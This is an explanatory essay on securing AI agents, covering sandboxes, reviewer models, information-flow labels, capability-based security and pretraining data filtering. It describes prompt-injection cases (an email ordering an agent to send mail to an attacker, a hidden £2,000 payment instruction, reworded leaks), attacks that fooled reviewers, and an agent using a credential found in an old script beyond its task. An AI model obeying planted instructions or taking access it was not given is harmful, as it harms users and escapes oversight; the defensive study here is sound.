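Like auto mode, a sandbox can let an agent do more by limiting it. Sandboxing reduced the damage commands could do, so Claude Code could ask for permission less often. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports an 84% fall in permission requests. But a sandbox has no information about what the user wants, so if it blocks an internet address, it blocks both harmless and harmful uses.

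Codex combines the two approaches by using a sandbox for most actions and a reviewing model for the rest. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Overall, OpenAI's sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's ninefold figure, which measures working time between interruptions.

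The reviewer caught 90.3% of a set of cases in which an agent went too far. As with the 1,053 testers, researchers had constructed these cases, so the figure may not carry over to real mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and they don't expect a system of this kind to offer guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, and recommend additional safeguards for that, including monitoring the model's reasoning.

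Sandboxes can also reduce what people can observe. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general office work, originally ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve a record of events afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

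## When should reading something cost an agent the right to act?

An agent should lose the right to take a consequential action, such as making a payment, once the model that chooses its actions has read text that an outsider could have written. Anthropic keeps files and web pages away from its classifier, but the agent has to read them to do its work. A guard can let the agent read whatever it needs and then restrict what it may do next, instead of judging each action separately.

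### How reading gives outsiders influence

The corridor robot's detector can be wrong, but nobody can use it to give the robot an order. A language model, however, receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence, and it may follow instructions in either. According to a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) shared on his blog, today's models have no mechanism for marking which parts of the sequence carry authority. If a developer puts special marks around untrusted text, an attacker can include the same marks in it.

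Each new source that an agent can read gives whoever writes it some influence over the agent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise some emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an order to ignore the agent's instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. An agent that used evidence perfectly could ignore this order and would lose nothing by reading the email, but nobody can rely on a language model to ignore it.

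Attackers can adapt to defences that detect planted instructions. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study of 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most had stopped nearly all attacks in their original evaluations. But when the researchers could keep adjusting their attacks, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

Models have become harder to fool since then. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tried 105 standard attacks on four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none succeeded, even with no security rules in force. But they note that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got around GPT-5.5's defences. A rule that restricts the agent after it reads untrusted text doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

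### Three older rules

In the 1970s, the computer scientists David Bell and Leonard LaPadula designed rules of this kind to keep military secrets from leaking. A program working at the "secret" level may read secret files but may write only to files that are at least as secret. To read a secret, a program therefore has to give up writing to public files while it works at that level.

Kenneth Biba's 1977 model protects trustworthy data from corruption. Under his *low-water mark* rule, a program drops to the trust level of the least trustworthy file it has read and can no longer change anything more trusted than that. For example, a program that opens a file from an unknown source could no longer change the system's settings.

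David Brewer and Michael Nash published the Chinese Wall model in 1989, with financial consultants in mind. An analyst may start with any bank's confidential files, but after reading them loses the right to read those of the bank's competitors. The analyst may still read an oil company's files.

These rules apply whether or not the file actually affected the program or the analyst. They forbid any action that might be unsafe given what has happened so far.

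### Adding up labels

*Information-flow control* applies the same idea to individual pieces of data. Each piece carries a *label* that records how far it is trusted and who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces, the result gets the lower of the two trust levels and only the readers that both have in common:

(t₁, R₁) combined with (t₂, R₂) = (min(t₁, t₂), R₁ ∩ R₂)

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara may read a trusted report, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read an untrusted email. A summary of both is untrusted, and only Ben and Cara may read it.

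Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that checks labels before the agent uses a tool. One rule allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it comes from a trusted context. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who have permission to read it. The second rule alone wouldn't stop a planted instruction from triggering a message, but it would limit who could receive the contents.

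A model's output gets the combined label of everything the model has read in the conversation, because nobody can be sure which parts shaped the output. The label can only become more restrictive as the agent reads. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the guard blocks an action because the agent's label is too low, further reading can't unblock it. For example, an agent that has read a stranger's email can't regain trust by then reading a long trusted document.

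### Paying an invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the new messages in an inbox and pay the electrician's invoice. The electrician's account number is in the user's contacts. The inbox contains the invoice and a stranger's message with a hidden instruction to send £2,000 to a different account.

| Step | Agent's trust level afterwards | May it make a payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the request | Trusted | Yes |
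| Looks up the electrician's account | Trusted | Yes |
| Opens the stranger's message | Untrusted | No |
| Opens the invoice | Untrusted | No |

After the third step, the guard blocks the payment tool, so the attack fails even if the agent tries to obey it. But the agent can't pay the electrician either. Leaving the stranger's message unopened wouldn't help, because the electrician is also an outsider, and opening the invoice would block the payment tool too.

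FIDES avoids this by keeping the untrusted text in a sealed *variable*, a named container whose contents the main model doesn't see. It works like this:

1. The agent fetches the messages. The main model receives only the names of the variables and any trusted details, such as a sender's address that the mail server has verified.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to find the amount due in the electrician's message. The answer goes into another sealed variable.
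3. The main model tells the payment tool to pay the amount in that variable to the account in the user's contacts. The tool receives the figure, but the main model never reads it.

The main model's context is still trusted, so the payment can go ahead. A hidden instruction might fool the second model, but that model can't pay anyone.

However, the guard still has to accept an untrusted amount. Costa and colleagues similarly allow messages with untrusted text, as long as the recipient comes from a trusted source. In the invoice example, an attacker who controlled the electrician's email could inflate the bill but couldn't change who gets the money. The owner could limit the damage by capping payments, or prevent it by requiring a trusted amount, which someone would have to confirm.

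Some tasks require the main model to use information from the untrusted text, such as whether an invoice exists when the user says "pay the invoice if there is one". FIDES allows for this by restricting the second model's answer to yes or no. An attacker can then influence the main model by at most one bit, compared with three bits for a choice of eight options and no fixed limit for free text. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. But an attacker who controls the answer can still do harm if the question is whether to cancel an order.

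### How many tasks the rules block

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, some with planted instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. The 21 attacks succeeded because the main model could open a sealed variable and continue as before.

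The zero result depends on accurate labels. The researchers marked every type of data that the benchmark's attackers used as untrusted. A company couldn't do the same for attacks it hadn't seen. The result shows that FIDES enforces its rules, but not that a company would label its own data correctly.

The rules also blocked legitimate work. This table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

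| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Rules, without sealed variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Sealed variables recovered some of the lost tasks, except in travel. There, the agent could use most tools even after reading untrusted data, so sealing gained little, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

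Many of the banking failures were intentional. Some tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Other failures happened because the agent read things it didn't need. In one Slack task, the user had already named the right channel, but the agent still asked for a list of channels, and the list lowered the agent's trust level.

In another banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see the dates and amounts, but the descriptions were in sealed variables. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without opening any descriptions. The rules allowed this because the agent had left the descriptions sealed, but it made the decision with less evidence.

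CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is stricter. The main model writes a complete program before it reads any data, so nothing it reads can change the plan. Willison welcomed it as a promising exception after two and a half years of little progress on prompt injection. But it works poorly for open-ended requests such as "read this file and do what it asks", because the plan can't depend on what the agent finds.

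Zhou and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, which uses a version of Biba's low-water mark. In ELBA, reading untrusted data lowers a sub-agent's label, but the sub-agent may keep using tools until it attempts an action not allowed at that label. With security rules on, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL, though the comparison covered only 21 Slack tasks.

They also tested ELBA against a worst case. Whenever a sub-agent received a planted instruction, the researchers removed its real task, so that the attacker's text was all it had to follow. They ran 735 of these tests on each model:

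| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without rules | Attacks that succeeded, with rules | Tasks completed, without rules | Tasks completed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 310 | 0 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 275 | 0 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 114 | 0 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 195 | 0 | 494 | 294 |

The rules help more when the model would otherwise have obeyed the attacker more often. Their drawbacks were large for every model, including GPT 5.4, which resisted the most attacks without them. For an agent that reads mostly harmless text and can do little damage, the drawbacks may outweigh the benefit.

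### How many approvals the rules save

These comparisons use an agent with no rules as the baseline, but many real agents have to ask a person before they do anything consequential. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that has to ask is the fairer baseline. A guard that uses labels needs to ask only when an action would break a rule.

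They tested four agents on AgentDojo, including their own, Prudentia, which builds on FIDES. The main model in Prudentia receives the security rules and the labels, so it can plan around them. Before opening a sealed variable, it has to explain why this is necessary and what it intends to do afterwards. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed for all the tasks it completed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
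|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Uses labels, without sealed variables | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Labels let the agent do more by itself, as auto mode did for Claude Code. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

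The researchers counted the actions that would have needed approval instead of asking real people, and assumed that a person would approve them in a harmless task and catch any attack. That assumption seems optimistic, given the testers who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. But if people pay more attention when they get fewer requests, a guard that requests approval less often might also make each approval more reliable.

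Prudentia can also prompt the user to *endorse* a piece of text (declare it trusted) instead of approving each action that follows. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a user who endorses the email without noticing a hidden instruction restores the agent's right to act on that instruction. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screens to future work.

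In a second test, agents used simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit to post a comment or upvote a post. Planted instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 58.3% of the Reddit tasks, compared with 25.0% for the ordinary agent, partly because the planted text kept confusing the ordinary agent. This was an easy case for sealed variables, since an agent can upvote a post without knowing what it says.

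### Recovering after a block

An agent whose label has dropped may be stuck for the rest of a long job. APPA, a system built by Kravchenko and colleagues, is designed to let it continue. When the guard blocks an action, it lists the ways the agent could make the action acceptable, such as completing a missing step or getting permission for that one action. This permission doesn't raise the agent's trust level or carry over to later actions. It can come from a fixed rule, a person or another AI model, so the number of human approvals depends on how a company sets up APPA.

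APPA can also avoid the drop by having a temporary copy of the agent do the reading. For example, a support agent may need details from a public web page before it updates an internal database. The copy reads the page and fills in a form with a ticket number, a severity level and a component name. The guard checks that each answer is in the right format and then discards the copy. If the company has decided to trust such answers, the original agent keeps its trust level. A planted instruction could still make the copy choose the wrong severity level, and discarding the copy doesn't undo anything it did to the outside world.

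Some tools read and act in a single step, so a guard that checks only the agent's current label may not stop a leak in time. One tool in the tests reads a confidential financial ledger and emails it. Before the call, the agent has read nothing secret, so its label would allow the email. APPA's guard checks the label the agent would have after reading the ledger and blocks the call if the recipient isn't allowed to see it.

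Across models and two sets of tests, agents with APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. These runs repeated only 44 different tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be. In the business tests, one model's completion rate fell from nearly 90% to 35% without the list of remedies and to 56.5% without the temporary copies. It still resisted every attack, so recovery helped it complete tasks but did not account for its security.

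APPA also completed about twice as many of the business tasks as two versions of FIDES, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs with those versions. These results are weak evidence about FIDES in general, because Kravchenko and colleagues set up both versions themselves, with policies that left out several of the restrictions the tasks tested, such as requiring certain steps to happen in order.

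### When no copied text remains

Labels are useful only if they follow the influence of what an agent has read, and that influence may leave no trace in the agent's words. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples. In the first, a web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report but to reword it, so a search for copied text finds nothing. In the second, a false "compliance update" in a search result makes an agent send its findings to an attacker's website instead of running some code, though the update's wording need not appear in what the agent sends. In the third, an agent saves a confidential forecast and uses it in a report days later, in a new session that has no record of where the forecast came from.

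Cai and colleagues built a program called NeuroTaint to find such influence in an agent's records after the agent has finished. It looks for copied words and then for similar meanings. If it finds neither, it uses a language model to estimate whether the agent would have taken the same action if it had read neutral text instead of the suspicious text. It also records where saved information came from. NeuroTaint doesn't block attacks, but it can help people investigate them.

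NeuroTaint was tested on 400 invented cases, including 200 in which untrusted text influenced a sensitive action. It found 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms. A version of FIDES that mainly looked for known paths between tools found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. The difference was especially large in 40 cases where the text affected only the agent's decisions. NeuroTaint found 37 of these, and the FIDES version found 17.

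The researchers designed these cases around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint looks for, so NeuroTaint might do less well elsewhere. The comparison is also unfair to FIDES. In the design Costa and colleagues describe, everything the main model produces after reading untrusted text is untrusted, however much it rewords the text, so the guard would block the agent in the second example from sending data to the attacker's website. The finding is evidence against systems that track copied text or fixed paths, and against any system that loses its labels when the agent saves something to memory.

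Labelling everything as untrusted has the opposite fault, because it blocks many actions that the untrusted text didn't influence. Costa and colleagues mention a method that estimates which messages influenced a model's answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone so that the new answer can have a less restrictive label. Without this second step, any influence that the estimate missed could let an attack through, and even NeuroTaint missed 13 of 200.

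### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers can avoid tracking influence by limiting which abilities an agent has at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can put instructions in the content that tell the agent to send them the private data, but removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

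Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this to other kinds of damage. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrusted input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant, which could follow the rule in three ways:

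| Property removed | How the assistant works |
|---|---|
| A | It processes messages only from trusted senders. |
| B | It works in a test environment with no real private data. |
| C | It sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. |

An agent can also change its properties during a session. It might search the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems. As with Biba's low-water mark, what it has read reduces what it may do later.

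The invoice agent has all three properties, so the Rule of Two would normally require a person to approve the payment. FIDES could let the agent pay without approval, because its labels track whether the untrusted text has reached the main model. The labels serve as a sensor for the guard, which, like other cautious guards, can permit more when it has better information about the situation. The Rule of Two needs no such information and is much easier to apply, but it restricts some agents unnecessarily.

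Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", including A with C. He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B could therefore change only things that don't matter much, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

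Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Developers now have to decide which systems are sensitive based on the damage an agent could do by changing them. A public forum contains no secrets, for example, but an agent that posts there under its user's name could still ruin the user's reputation. FIDES deals with this case more directly. If the owner classes posting as consequential, the guard blocks it after the agent reads untrusted text, even if no private data is involved.

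Meta acknowledges that an agent that follows the rule can still pass on false information. FIDES also lets an agent reply to its user after reading untrusted text, unless the owner classes replies as consequential. So if the invoice agent opens the stranger's message and loses the right to pay, it could still tell the user that the electrician has a new account number, and the user might then send the money.

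## When does perceiving a thing give an agent the power to use it?

Perceiving a thing gives an agent the power to use it if knowledge is all the computer requires for access. A password works this way, since anyone who reads it can use it. So does a file's name, if the agent already runs with all its user's rights and needs only the name to open the file. In a system such as FIDES, an agent loses some of its rights when it reads untrusted text, but if the text contains a working password, the agent also gains new ones.

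### Names, references and secrets

Most operating systems attach an *access control list* to each file, which records who may read or change it. A program runs as the user who started it, so it can do whatever the lists allow that user to do. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* gives the example of Solitaire. The game only needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file, but it could also search the user's email and sell what it found.

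*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without having to select it. The paper compares it to a door that has no key and opens by itself for the right people. A program with ambient authority over a file needs only the file's name to use the file.

The main alternative, from a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, is the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives the right to use it. According to *Secure Abstraction with Code Capabilities* (2012), they were the first to use the term in this sense. The operating system keeps each program's capabilities in a protected list, and the program refers to them by position, as in "write this to item 3". Another program that learns the number 3 can use it only to refer to item 3 on its own list.

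Unix supports both designs, as Miller and Shapiro show with two commands that copy a file:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

The first command gives the program `cp` two file names, and `cp` has to open the files itself. Since the user might name any file, `cp` needs access to all of them. With the second command, the user's shell (the program that interprets commands) opens both files and passes `cat` two *file descriptors*, which work much like capabilities. `cat` could do this job with no other access, but in practice it still gets all the user's rights.

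A capability can also be a secret string that is too long to guess. The Amoeba operating system worked this way, and so do many access tokens and private links on the web. *Secure Abstraction with Code Capabilities* describes links to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services that contain a request, an expiry time and a signature. Anyone who reads such a link can use it until it expires.

| Design | What the agent reads | What it can do as a result |
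|---|---|---|
| All the user's rights | A file's name | Whatever the user may do to that file |
| Protected references | A file's name | Nothing new |
| Secret strings | The string | Whatever the string permits |

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes access to data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". A program can have any number it can work out, even someone's private key. But it can't get a protected reference by reading or reasoning. A program can have a reference from the start, get one by creating the resource, be given one by the program that created it, or receive one in a message from a program that already has it.

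Protected references depend on an operating system or programming language to enforce these rules, and no single system controls every computer on a network. Miller's language, E, therefore uses cryptography to extend references across machines. To make first contact, one person can send another a web-style address, so even E has some strings that give whoever reads them access to an object.

### Reading data and reading capabilities

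In 1984 the computer scientist W. E. Boebert argued that capabilities alone could not enforce Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules, which forbid a program to write to less secret files. Miller and colleagues reconstruct his attack:

1. A program at the low level has a capability to write to a low-level file. It stores a copy of that capability in the file.
2. A program at the secret level, which may read low-level files, reads the capability.
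3. The secret program can now write to the low-level file, so it copies secrets into it.

Here, reading a less secret file gives the secret program the power the rules were meant to deny it, even though they treat such reading as harmless.

Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if any program that can read data can also read capabilities. Most capability systems control the two separately. If the secret program may read only data from the low-level file, it can't get a capability there. They also cite a formal proof that systems with these separate controls can enforce the secrecy rules. Boebert's argument does apply to systems whose capabilities are secret strings that programs can copy like any other text, although engineers have modified some of these systems to prevent the attack.

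### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a file name caused damage at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file called STAT, in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.

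The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned this name told the compiler to write the debugging output to that file. The user wasn't allowed to change BILL, but the compiler was, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for each write. It should have used the company's permission to write the statistics and the user's permission to write the debugging output.

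The obvious fixes didn't work well. The compiler could have refused to write debugging output to SYSX, but some users might have had good reasons to put it there. It could have refused the name BILL, but that would have protected only one of the sensitive files. Tymshare eventually let programs choose between their two sources of authority, but some programs soon needed more than two.

With capabilities, the compiler would have one for STAT, and the user would supply another for the output file. A user who had no capability for BILL could not supply one. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a software blog, quotes Hardy's summary of the principle as "don't separate designation from authority".

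Capabilities don't make every deputy reliable. The compiler could still write debugging output to STAT by mistake, and Miller and colleagues note that even with distinct keys, a program can be confused if it tries every key it has. Hardy reports that capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, but he gives no measurements. He also worked for the company behind KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system, so he had an interest in the comparison.

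### Permission and authority

The user in Hardy's story had no *permission* to change BILL but had the *authority* to overwrite it. Miller defines a program's permission as what it may do directly to the resources it can access, while its authority also includes everything it can cause through other programs. For example, Bob may not write to a computer's password file, but he may send messages to Alice, who may. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks, Bob has authority over the file without having permission to write to it.

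A list of permissions therefore can't show everything a program could do. An analyst can safely estimate its authority by assuming that every program is hostile and will use its permissions in any way it can. An analyst who does this will never miss a danger, but will rule out many harmless arrangements. If Alice's code only adds today's date to the file, Bob can't use her to change a password, and an analyst who knows this can safely let Bob send her messages. As with a cautious guard, better information makes it possible to permit more.

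Miller's definitions were informal. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal versions for a small programming language.

### Rights that move information and rights that move power

The *take-grant model*, which dates from the 1970s, represents programs and files as points and rights as labelled arrows between them. Read and write rights let a program transfer information. A take right over B lets program A copy any right that B has, and a grant right over B lets A give B any right that A has. Programs can also create new points and give up rights. With these rules, a computer can quickly work out whether a program could ever acquire a particular right.

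For example, a helper program can read and write a payroll file, and an agent has one right over the helper:

agent → helper → payroll file

| Agent's right over the helper | Can the agent learn the payroll figures? | Can it get its own right to the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Yes, if the helper passes them on | No |
| Take | Yes | Yes, without the helper's cooperation |
| Grant | Yes, if the helper cooperates | Yes, if the helper cooperates |

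The grant right seems to transfer power only from the agent to the helper, but the two can reverse the direction:

1. The agent creates an empty folder, over which it has take and grant rights.
2. It gives the helper its grant right over the folder.
3. The helper grants the folder the right to read the payroll file.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

If the owner then shuts down the helper, an agent that could only read what the helper passed on learns nothing more, but an agent with its own right to the payroll file can keep using it. Matt Bishop and Lawrence Snyder distinguished these two kinds of transfer in 1979, and Miller adapted their distinction to separate permission from authority.

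Sending information can still give an agent power if the recipient acts on it. Suppose the agent's only right over the helper is to write to it, so it can send messages but can't take or grant anything. If the helper enters any figure it receives into the payroll file, the agent has the authority to change people's pay. Similarly, a stranger who can only send text can plant an instruction in an email and gain authority through whatever the AI agent does in response.

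### Sealed boxes

Some systems let a program hold a capability without being able to use it. *Cerisier* (2026) describes this for a capability machine, a processor design in which the hardware protects capabilities. To *seal* a capability, a program combines it with a sealing capability. Whoever holds the sealed result can store it or pass it on, but can't use or change it. A program with the matching authority can *unseal* it to recover the original.

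A program needs both a sealed box and its unsealer to get what the box contains. Security researchers call this *rights amplification*, because the two together give more power than they do separately. For instance, a bank's customer could give an AI agent a sealed capability to make a payment, and the agent could deliver it to the bank but, without the unsealer, couldn't spend the money.

Sealing can also establish where something came from. If a program keeps the sealer private and lets everyone use the unsealer, anyone who opens a box can be sure who sealed it, as with a digital signature. If the sealer is public and the unsealer is private, anyone can send a box that only one recipient can open, as with encryption.

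A program can use something that it can't inspect. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes "sentry" capabilities in CHERI, a family of processor designs. A sentry is a sealed reference to code. A program that has one can start that code, because the hardware unseals the reference at that moment, but the program can't change the sentry or use it to read or write memory.

In *Cerisier*'s machine, a program can check whether a capability is sealed, and with what type of seal, without unsealing it. If each company used its own type of seal, a program holding a sealed capability could learn which company the capability belonged to.

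A program with an unsealer may also become a confused deputy. *Confused Deputy*, a forum post about Hardy's example, identifies two essential conditions: the name of the resource doesn't carry the full authority needed to use it, and the program uses its own permission implicitly. Both conditions can hold when a program opens sealed boxes for others. Suppose a printing service has an unsealer for all its customers' documents, and people copy the boxes freely because they are useless without an unsealer. Ben could then send the service a copy of Ann's box and ask for a printout. To avoid printing Ann's document for him improperly, the service would need separate evidence that Ben is allowed to read it.

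### The Grant Matcher puzzle

Another disputed power is the ability to check whether two references lead to the same thing. In the Grant Matcher puzzle, Alice and Dana each choose a charity, and a foundation will add £100 if they choose the same one. Each gives the foundation's program a reference to her charity, and the program must determine whether both references lead to the same one.

The program can't rely on the charities' names, because Dana could give a fake charity any name. It also can't rely on querying Dana's charity to check whether it is the same as Alice's, because a fake could return "yes". If the foundation then sent the £100 to Dana's reference, she could keep it. A built-in equality test would prevent this by comparing the references themselves.

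However, the same test would let programs detect harmless substitutes. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol but be able to withdraw it later. Miller, Yee and Shapiro describe how she can give him a *forwarder*, which passes his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. Bob can use the forwarder as if it were Carol. But if he also has a direct reference to Carol, an equality test would reveal the substitution, and he might suspect Alice of filtering or recording his messages. The test could also make the Grant Matcher reject an honest donor whose reference to the charity went through a forwarder.

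Capability systems differ on whether to allow this test, so Miller leaves equality out of his general model. His language E includes a test, but it works only once the system has established what both references point to. Programmers can use it to write a function called `join`, which takes two references and returns a promise for a single reference to the object they share. The foundation could send its payment to that promised reference. E would deliver the payment if the references matched and discard it if they didn't. The payment would stay on the foundation's side until the test was complete, so a fake charity would never receive it.

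Programs also need equality tests to recognise people. *Conundrum*, a discussion on the Spritely Institute's forum, gives the example of a petname database, which stores the names a user has chosen for their contacts. When a reference arrives, the program has to check whether it leads to someone the user already knows. Spritely's developers found that the program had to wait until references had fully resolved before comparing them, or it might fail to recognise a contact.

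### When AI agents find credentials

AI agents often work with both ambient authority and secret strings. A coding agent that runs with all its user's rights can open almost any file on the computer, including some that contain passwords or access tokens.

Suppose a user asks an agent to update a test website, but the site's token has expired. The agent searches the computer, finds a token for the live website in an old script, and uses that instead. Reading the script gave the agent the power to change the live website, even though nobody gave it a new tool. Claude Code's classifier has a rule against searching for credentials like this. A sandbox that hides the script would be more reliable, because it wouldn't depend on the classifier's judgment.

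An AI agent's tools can also become confused deputies. *String processing errors*, a mailing-list discussion, describes a tool that is supposed to open files only in the folder `/data`. A language model gives it the path `/data/../etc/passwd`. The path starts with the right folder, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so it leads to a system file. As with Hardy's compiler, the name comes from one source and the right to open the file from another. One participant points out that directories in capability systems such as KeyKOS needn't have a way up, so a tool with a capability for one directory couldn't escape it this way.

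Capabilities are harder to use when nobody knows in advance what the agent will need. A user who wants a particular file summarised can give the agent that file alone. But someone who asks an agent to find out why a website is slow can't list every relevant file beforehand, so the agent needs broader access or a way to request more as it works.

Developers can limit the damage by restricting what each token can access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. According to TinyFish, a company newsletter, MCP's authorization rules as of June 2025 include tokens that are tied to a particular service and limited to the rights an agent needs. If an agent sends such a token to a malicious tool, the tool can't use it to access the user's other services.

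| Token for updating the test website | What someone who reads it can do |
|---|---|
| Works for all the user's services | Use any of them until the user cancels the token |
| Works for the web-hosting service only | Change any of the user's websites, including the live one |
| Works for the test website only, for one hour | Change the test website during that hour |

TinyFish describes MCP's measures as the core mechanisms of capability-based security. That seems too generous, because these tokens are strings and the agent may still name the website separately. An agent with the second token in the table could change the live website if it confused the two sites. APPA's one-off permissions are narrower, since each covers only one action.

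A developer can also keep the token away from the agent. The agent sends its request to a separate program, which adds the token and passes the request on. The agent can't leak a token it never reads, but it may still have the authority the token provides. If the program forwards every request, a planted instruction could still make the agent damage the live website. The developer can block this route by having the program forward only updates to the test website.

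## Does an AI model need to recognise harm in order to avoid it?

An AI model usually needs to recognise harmful behaviour, such as insulting someone, in order to avoid it. But developers can keep dangerous information, such as how to make a virus more infectious, out of a model's training, much as they can keep an access token away from an agent. The model then can't pass that information on, so it may not need to recognise the harm.

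The classifier in Claude Code is separate from the agent it screens, but a model can also learn to refuse requests itself. Some researchers argue that the model must first represent a hazard internally, just as a robot arm's filter must recognise a laptop to keep water away from it. Others argue that a model is safer if it knows nothing about the hazard, because people can trick or retrain it into revealing what it knows.

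They disagree mainly about *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text using a huge collection of documents. Developers often filter toxic or dangerous documents out of it. Later training teaches the model how to respond to people, including what to refuse.

### Learning from toxic text

Filtering toxic text out of a model's training data makes the model less likely to write such text but also worse at detecting it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, using models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote toxic text least often but were the worst at identifying it, even after extra training on that task. Models trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents, were the best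 at identifying it. That filter also reduced the amount of training text, so having less text can't fully explain why models trained without the most toxic documents were worse at the task.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on toxic text makes it easier to detoxify later. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data, in steps of five percentage points.

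To measure how distinctly each model represented toxicity, the researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that try to separate toxic from harmless text using only the model's internal activity. With 25% 4chan posts in a model's training data, the probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than with clean text alone. But more of the model's components produced highly accurate probes, and these are the components that matter for *steering*, a method that shifts the activity of selected components away from the direction associated with toxicity while the model writes.

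The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on a test called ToxiGen:

| Training text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic. Its better representation of toxicity helped only when the researchers used it to change what the model wrote.

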